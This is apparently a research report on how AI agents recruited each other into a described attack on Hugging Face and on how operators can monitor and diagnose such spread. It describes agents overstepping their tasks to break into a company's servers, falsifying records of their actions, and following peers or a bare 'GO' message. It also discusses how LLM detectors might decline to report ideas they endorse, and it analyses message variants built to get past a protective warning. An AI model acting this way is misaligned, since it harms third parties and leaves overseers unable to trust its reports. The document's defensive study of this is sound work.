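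### Why hundreds joined the attack

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have needed a recruiter. Early on 11 July, agents posted a working way to get data out of the company's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were already working on Hugging Face, and the share then rose quickly. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack started, and over 90% of them took part.

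Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list each one's reasons for joining. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
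| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main reason for about 30. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so direct recruitment probably explains a minority of the conversions in that hour.

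A shared problem explains much of the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. About 95% of the agents also ran on the same unreleased model. Agents with the same model and the same difficulty would tend to look for the same information, even if they had never been in contact. But this can't explain why hundreds of them turned to one company within hours. They did so after reading about a discovery that worked and that they could use themselves.

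Some agents also took their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One admitted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the imitation in Vaid's experiments.

Training may have made the agents readier to join. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, and later found that training had also reinforced some improvised collaboration it had not allowed. On the board, agents often took up an open job without much thought about whether doing so would help their own task. A trained habit of joining in would produce this behaviour without any persuasion. The test's instructions are a less likely cause, since one agent remarked that its task did not tell agents to help each other. However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI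 did not publish the exact prompt.

### Agents that declined or hesitated

A few agents read the board and did not join the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack clearly unethical and another that recognised it as hacking and decided not to take part. Others refused particular tactics. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and posted on the board asking for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

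One agent paused after telling itself that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed as if it now had permission. The message contained no argument, so the first agent seems to have responded to the message's apparent authority.

Agent KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word. KAM1196A reasoned that it didn't want to waste its remaining budget, but that the result would be very valuable to many others. It apparently decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

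Pressing KAM1196A made sense for a recruiter, because an agent that has already agreed is more likely to give in than one that has walked away. An agent that wanted converts for their own sake should also have pursued those that walked away, as the Gemini agents in the coding team pursued holdouts. The published accounts don't mention any such pursuit, but they give only examples of refusals and don't report what happened after each one.

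### Messages that were easy to reuse

Some practices spread on the board because agents could easily copy them. When the list of messages grew too long, one agent set up an inbox for replies and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its inbox received messages. Later, an agent looked at a third agent's inbox and copied the arrangement so that it would have less to read. No one had to persuade these agents to set up inboxes. The first two inboxes also suggest that not every similarity on the board came from copying.

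Ready-made code also spread well. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify records of their actions before the agent whose method became popular. One of the three stopped running seconds after its success. The other two don't seem to have posted code with instructions, as the later agent did. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why their methods did not spread, though they also say their reconstructed times could be wrong. A bundle of code was the most important post on the board by their measure of how often and how strongly other agents reacted.

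These examples fit the definition of a transmissible variant, but they show little sign of content urging readers to spread it. In the messages the investigators quote, agents request replies, files or actions, but never ask readers to pass the message on. Agents mostly copied material that helped them with their own work.

The mistaken belief about the scorer may have spread differently. Agents could test most theories on the board. Several predicted when the next wave of crashes would come, and others dropped a theory when the crashes didn't fit it. But an agent shut down after submitting its work, so it could not report that the scorer had accepted its flag. Agents that thought the flag was enough could submit it and leave, while those that believed in a stricter check had a reason to stay and post about it. The belief in a stricter check could therefore have become more common on the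 board without being more convincing.

This is only a possibility. Some agents got the belief from a paper about ExploitGym that describes such a check, so they didn't need to hear it from each other. To test this, an investigator would have to find out how many agents submitted their flags early and what they believed when they did. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at what agents finally submitted.

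### Records that would separate the explanations

The investigators had much richer material than an ordinary message log, but no comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the records covered only those that had come across the board or taken part in the intrusion. We therefore can't tell from the records how many agents would have gone looking for Hugging Face data on their own.

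| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Budget and poisoned status of every agent on the board at the time of each request | Whether recruiters chose low-budget agents more often than chance would predict |
| Everything an agent had read before it joined | Whether it joined after a request, a useful discovery or news that others were joining |
| Records of agents with the same tasks that never found the board | How much of the behaviour came from the tasks and the model |
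| Every refusal, with the messages that followed it | Whether recruiters moved on, or pursued agents that could not help |
| Dated versions of reused messages and code | Whether agents copied them or invented them separately |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of agents on the board had little budget left, and that recruiters approached 20 agents for risky experiments. Suppose also that 16 of those 20 were low on budget, compared with the four expected by chance. If low-budget agents received only about 20% of the requests for ordinary work, the recruiters were matching agents to jobs. If low-budget agents received 80% of those requests too, they may just have been easier to reach. Recruiters could know agents' budgets because agents often stated them in their messages. OpenAI had these figures removed from the published versions, so it would have to do this calculation itself or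 let outsiders do it.

The three investigators also had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that these agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated, which would make the behaviour look more strategic than it was. The investigators had little time to check the reasons in the table, or to read the results of their searches for joint projects and team structures. OpenAI also allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased many of the others.

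The period studied ended on 13 July and included almost none of the earlier training, although agents had used similar boards since May. It is therefore unclear whether PHASEONE[big] worked out for itself that recruiters would be useful or had learned during training to delegate.

A devaluation test could help to settle that. Experimenters could restore a coordinating agent to a point just before it appointed a recruiter, then truthfully tell some copies that the scorer checks only the flag. They would tell control copies something equally surprising about a different test. A strategic recruiter that believed the news should submit its flag and stop asking others to take risks, unless it also wanted to help agents that hadn't heard. Telling it that every agent had received the news would remove that reason. If it still appointed recruiters, a habit from training would be a better explanation.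 Only OpenAI could run this test on the agents that led the attack, because it has deactivated their model and locked it away, and the investigators could not run it. Other researchers could try the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

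## Set up monitoring and weigh the evidence

Investigators of an incident can use only the records the operator kept, as was the case after the Hugging Face attack. By planning ahead, an operator can keep the records needed to distinguish a strategic recruiter from a host repeating a message.

### What to log

| Record | What it helps to test | What a log of successful spread would hide |
|---|---|---|
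| Every approach, and every contact the agent could have approached | Whether the agent picks useful targets or offers the message to whomever it meets | Refusals, and contacts the agent passed over |
| Each target's permissions, workload and habits at the time | Whether usefulness, receptiveness or risk explains the choice | How the converts differ from everyone else |
| The sender's task and budget, and what it had read about the value of recruits | Whether approaches respond to cost and stop when help is no longer useful | Approaches the agent gave up because they no longer paid |
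| The full message as the host sent it, as the target stored it and as the target sent it on | Whether requests fit the target, and which parts survive copying | Versions that died out |
| Every change to a memory file, with its author and time | Whether a host keeps the message and where the next agent finds it | Hosts that took up the message and later deleted it |

Separate records of each agent are not enough to show how agents affect one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking which agent changed shared memory and whether the change unexpectedly reached other agents. Agents may also communicate outside the channel that the operator logs, as the Hugging Face attackers did. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that monitors how agents' programs interact with the operating system. In one case study, it showed that agents working on the same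 code were delaying each other by locking files, which monitoring inside each agent's own software could not show.

The operator should keep the log where agents can't read it. Otherwise an archive of every message becomes another place to pick one up.

### How missing failures distort the picture

Earlier researchers had reconstructed how several email petitions spread, including one about National Public Radio with 2,442 signers, and had found long, thin chains. To examine this puzzle, Golub and Jackson (2010) simulated a much simpler process in which each signer sent the petition to 30 people, who independently decided whether to sign it and send it on. On average, each signer brought in just under one other signer.

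Most of these simulated petitions were too small for anyone to notice, according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010). Golub and Jackson kept only the rare large ones. They sampled about 70 copies from each, the number the earlier researchers had recovered for the radio petition, and used the signatures to reconstruct the rest. The reconstructions had the same long, thin shape as the real petitions. Some simulated signers had brought in as many as eight others, but the reconstruction made most of them appear to have brought in exactly one. Similarly, a recruiter that wins over eight agents directly may look like an ordinary link in a chain if the operator recovers only a few copies of its message.

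Looking only at large clusters also distorts estimates of R. In a finished cluster of *n* hosts, every host except the first came from another, so the average number of new hosts per host is

(n − 1)/n

A cluster of ten hosts gives an estimate of 0.9, and a cluster of 100 gives 0.99, whatever the true R. An operator who investigates only clusters of ten or more will therefore always estimate R to be at least 0.9. If the true R is 0.8, about 45% of first hosts win over nobody in a simple random model, and only about 12% of clusters reach ten hosts. Counting every cluster, including the first hosts that won over nobody, corrects the estimate, because the average cluster then has five hosts, four of them new, which gives 4/5, or 0.8.

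Missing cases can also make R look too low. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* explains that if health officials miss cases at random, chains of infection look shorter than they are. If finding one case leads officials to search for others, the chains they know about can be longer than average. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* avoids this problem by estimating transmission from what happened after people exposed at Disneyland went home. It leaves out the initial outbreak there, which had attracted attention because of its size. An operator could likewise leave out the cluster that raised the alarm and count how many agents its hosts convert from then on.

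### Detectors for messages and detectors for patterns

Appeals to spread content are visible in a single message, so an operator can search for them directly. Repeated text is also easy to find, even if each copy looks harmless. Redwood Research suggests tracking how often agents refer to each stored memory and looking for memories that change what agents do.

Such searches produce many false alarms because most messages are innocent. In the Moltbook search by Papadopoulos and colleagues, only about 6% of the keyword matches were real attempts to spread something. Suppose a better detector catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags only 1% of other posts. That search covered roughly 700,000 posts with 2,000 attempts. With those numbers, the detector would flag 1,800 attempts and 6,980 other posts, so about four in five flags would be false.

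An LLM detector may be persuaded by the messages it reads. Redwood Research warns that an AI that comes to endorse a spreading idea may choose not to report it. An operator can check for this by planting known examples among the messages and seeing whether the detector keeps reporting them.

A strategic recruiter may send nothing that such a detector could catch. A request to open some whale recordings, for example, looks suspicious only when the operator compares it with the agent's assigned task and other requests.

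*PropGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across many messages. It builds a graph of the interactions among agents over time, and a model searches it for parts that harmful influence may have reached. The system then flags agents as compromised, repairs the response at the source and replays what followed. It can trace an influence to its source, but to detect strategic recruitment, an operator would also have to record how useful each target was to the sender.

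Ordinary events, such as a project ending, a budget shrinking or an agent losing permissions, can test a recruiter's incentives without a planned experiment. For example, an agent might send ten requests a day until its project ends, and two a day afterwards. If agents whose projects continued went from ten to eight over the same period, the end of the project probably accounts for about six of the eight daily requests that disappeared. The comparison group matters because a busy week or a software update could have reduced everyone's messages.

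Pattern detectors need data from many recruitment attempts. A recruiter that needs only the archive agent may send one request, get what it wants and stop. For valuable resources, requiring approval for access is safer than waiting for a pattern to appear.

### What a warning can stop

Agents can also act as detectors. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the end of the default SOUL.md, warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and telling the agent not to comply if another agent asked it to do something and pass the request on. The warning completely stopped the four action messages, which asked agents to do things such as run an install script.

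The researchers then used their evolutionary procedure to look for versions of the message that would get past the warning, testing them only on Claude Haiku 4.5. The LLM that wrote the new versions could read the failed conversations. After 15 generations and more than 150 versions, none had spread beyond the first new agent, and most had failed to persuade even that one. In rare cases, the target performed the action but refused to pass the message on.

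One LLM wrote the 150 versions, many were revisions of one another, and the researchers tested them on a single model. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a random sample of everything an attacker might write, which would suggest that fewer than about 2% could succeed. The researchers accept that a message built on a more sophisticated attack might get through.

Targets that had the warning often persuaded the host to remove the message from its SOUL.md. This is useful but complicates monitoring, because the warning also spreads from agent to agent and may include a request to warn others. A detector that flags every request to share will flag both the original message and the warning.

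The warning worked so well because the messages relied on an open request to pass them on. When that request was less clear, agents stopped spreading them. A recruiter that wants the archive agent to open some recordings doesn't need to ask it to pass the message on, so the recruiter's request doesn't match what the warning describes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the warning would protect against such a recruiter.

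Researchers could test this by giving agents two kinds of request, with and without the warning. One would ask only for help, and the other would also ask the agent to recruit others. If the warning cut the share of agents that agreed to the recruiting request from 60% to 2%, but the share that agreed to the help-only request just from 60% to 55%, it would offer almost no protection against direct recruitment. A broader warning could tell agents to check with the operator before taking on work outside their task, but this would also slow legitimate cooperation.

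### What happens inside the model

Some evidence about why hosts pass messages on comes from the models' internal computations. As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for each of two sets of texts, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents some of the difference between the sets. They can then add more or less of that direction while the model is writing, which is called steering, to see how the difference affects its behaviour.

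Papadopoulos and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. One set of texts contained the themes that recurred in their messages, such as resonance and surviving memory loss. The other used plain language to express the same beliefs and the same aim of spreading them. The resulting direction was similar to those for melancholy and for personas such as an oracle, but unlike the one for a student.

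The researchers then gave each model a passion or belief, a tool for messaging other agents, and the question "What do you want to do?" Both models sent messages substantially more often as the researchers added more of the direction, until Gemma's writing became incoherent. One unsteered Gemma agent that loved books planned to write a file of recommendations, while a steered one recommended a novel to another agent.

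This supports the idea that the themes themselves make a host more likely to reach out, without the host calculating what a recruit could do for it. However, the researchers note that the themed texts may have contained stronger appeals to spread the belief than the plain ones. The direction would then include the effect of those appeals, and steering could increase messaging even if the themes had no effect. To rule this out, researchers could have people rate how strongly each text urges sharing, then build the direction only from pairs with equal ratings.

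Even without this problem, the experiment couldn't show whom the models would choose to contact. A follow-up could use the directory from the targeting test, in which some contacts can open the whale recordings and others can't. If steering increased messages to both groups equally, it would be making the agent more talkative. If it mainly increased messages to contacts who can open the recordings, it might be strengthening the agent's pursuit of its goal.

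### When the agent suspects a test

A test is informative only if the agent behaves in it as it would in ordinary work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. They gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the figures don't measure how often they think about it unprompted.

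An agent may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six models could be used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the strength of the signal in the activations only weakly predicted which answers would mention a test. Searching an agent's reasoning for the word "test" is therefore a poor way to find out whether it suspects one, though models may be starting to voice their suspicions more often. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models.

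It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering one model to be more aware of being evaluated reduced its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it the other way hardly changed the rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

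The effect may depend on what the agent thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. An agent might likewise recruit more readily if it thinks the test is about teamwork than if it thinks the test is about safety.

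This uncertainty weakens the evidence from a clean result, meaning a test in which the agent doesn't try to recruit anyone. Suppose 95% of harmless agents produce a clean result, and so do 20% of strategic recruiters that think the situation is real. If every recruiter thinks it is real, a clean result is almost five times as likely from a harmless agent as from a recruiter. If half of the recruiters suspect a test and all of those hold back, 60% of recruiters produce a clean result. A clean result is then only about 1.6 times as likely from a harmless agent, which is barely reassuring.

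In the test of whether an agent stops recruiting when recruits would hurt its goal, suspicion can also make a host look strategic when it isn't. A note saying that recruits will ruin the catalogue may look more like a test than the control note about an unrelated project. A host that stops only after the first note may have stopped because it suspected a test, not because it cared about the catalogue. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measures both how often models mention a test unprompted and how well they recognise one when asked. Experimenters could similarly ask separate copies of the agent how much each note seems like a test, and rewrite any that stand out.

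Telling the agent that it is deployed may not help much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker more often when something suggests it is being evaluated. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Falsely denying the test would also teach agents to distrust their operator. Changes that happen anyway in real work, such as the end of a project, avoid both problems.

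### Combining the results

The test results may conflict. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly each result supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the agent is a strategic recruiter, divided by its probability if the agent is a host repeating a message. A ratio above 1 favours the recruiter explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours the host explanation.

The figures below are invented. To get real ones, researchers could build some agents that recruit to achieve a goal and others that only carry a message, then run the same tests on both.

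| Result | Probability for a recruiter | Probability for a host | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent favours useful contacts | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| It stops when recruits would hurt its goal | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Requests to share become more common from hop to hop | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

If the results are independent, the investigator can multiply these ratios by the prior odds, which express how likely each explanation seemed before the tests:

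final odds = prior odds × 4 × 6 × 0.5

With even prior odds, the final odds are 12 to 1 in favour of a recruiter, a probability of about 92%.

The results of the first two tests may not be independent, though. A message might tell its hosts both to approach archive agents and to stop when recruits damage the work, so its hosts would do well on both tests. Suppose 40% of the hosts that favour useful contacts also stop when recruits would hurt the goal, instead of 10%, while the figure for recruiters remains 60%. The second ratio is then only 60/40, or 1.5, and the final odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. Researchers have to run both tests on the same agents to detect this connection.

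Prior odds matter even more. If only 1 case in 100 involves a strategic recruiter and the rest involve hosts, the prior odds of a recruiter are 1 to 99.

| Are the first two results independent? | Probability of a recruiter, even prior odds | Probability of a recruiter, prior odds of 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 92% | 11% |
| No | 75% | 3% |

An investigator who ignored how rare recruiters are could therefore be almost certain of the wrong answer. But the prior should describe cases like this one. If a detector flagged the agent for favouring useful contacts, recruiters are probably more common among such cases than among all agents. The investigator can start from that higher rate, but mustn't then count the same preference again as a test result.

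There is little evidence to base a prior on. The forum version of Redwood Research's post argues that selection among text memories should be less intense than training, so power-seeking values are very unlikely to emerge during deployment if training has not already produced them. If this is right, the prior should give more weight to the spread of faults that developers have already seen in training, such as cheating on tests. The argument is weaker if developers worked hard to prevent scheming in training but did nothing to prevent it during deployment.

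The ratios can also be badly wrong. An estimate of 10% might come from two hosts out of 20, and the true rate could easily be 30%. The second ratio would then be 2 instead of 6, and the odds of 12 to 1 would fall to 4 to 1. The investigator should repeat the calculation with less favourable figures and report the range.

The odds also compare only two explanations, so before relying on them, the investigator has to rule out causes that need no open appeal, such as a shared instruction. If that instruction were changed to have agents ask the archive for help and stop when the help caused trouble, the first two results would be as likely as they would be with a recruiter.

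### Responding to each diagnosis

If the evidence points to a strategic recruiter, the operator should stop it from messaging others or assigning them work, but keep its files and context for further tests. Its targets need to know what it was asking for, because a general warning about messages that spread may not cover that request. If it was trying to get the whale recordings, the archive should require approval before anyone opens them.

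The operator should then remove the reason for recruiting by changing the agent's goal or, if the goal is harmless, giving the agent an approved way to ask for help. The operator should also check the agents it recruited, since some may have adopted the goal and begun recruiting others to pursue it. New requests for another source of the same recordings probably mean that an agent is still pursuing the goal.

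For a transmissible variant, the operator needs to reduce R below 1. Removing agents' ability to edit the file that enters their system prompt might be enough. If each host meets five agents, the infection rates in the virus chains give an R of 2.75 for hosts with the message in SOUL.md (5 × 55%) and 0.85 for hosts with it only in ordinary files (5 × 17%). The real effect could be smaller, because the agents that chose ordinary files may already have been less committed to the message.

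The operator should also remove the message from shared files and add the warning before restarting the agents. If the warning works, the operator may not have to reset every host at once. Redwood Research also suggests dividing long-term memory into several independent banks. This limits how far a message can travel and gives investigators separate groups to compare.

If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the operator should first save a copy of every agent's state, since resetting the agents destroys evidence about both explanations. The operator can then limit either kind of spread by adding the warning, pausing changes to shared memory and requiring approval for valuable resources. The next test should have a result that could change the response. For example, spending a week measuring how a message changed makes little sense if the operator would reset the agents whatever the result.

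Whether to restrict the agents further depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If tighter restrictions would set work back five days but prevent a recruiter from causing 50 days of damage, they are worthwhile when the probability of a recruiter is above 10%. The operator should impose them at 11%, even though the agent is probably not a recruiter. At 3%, the expected damage is a day and a half, so the less disruptive precautions are enough while testing continues.
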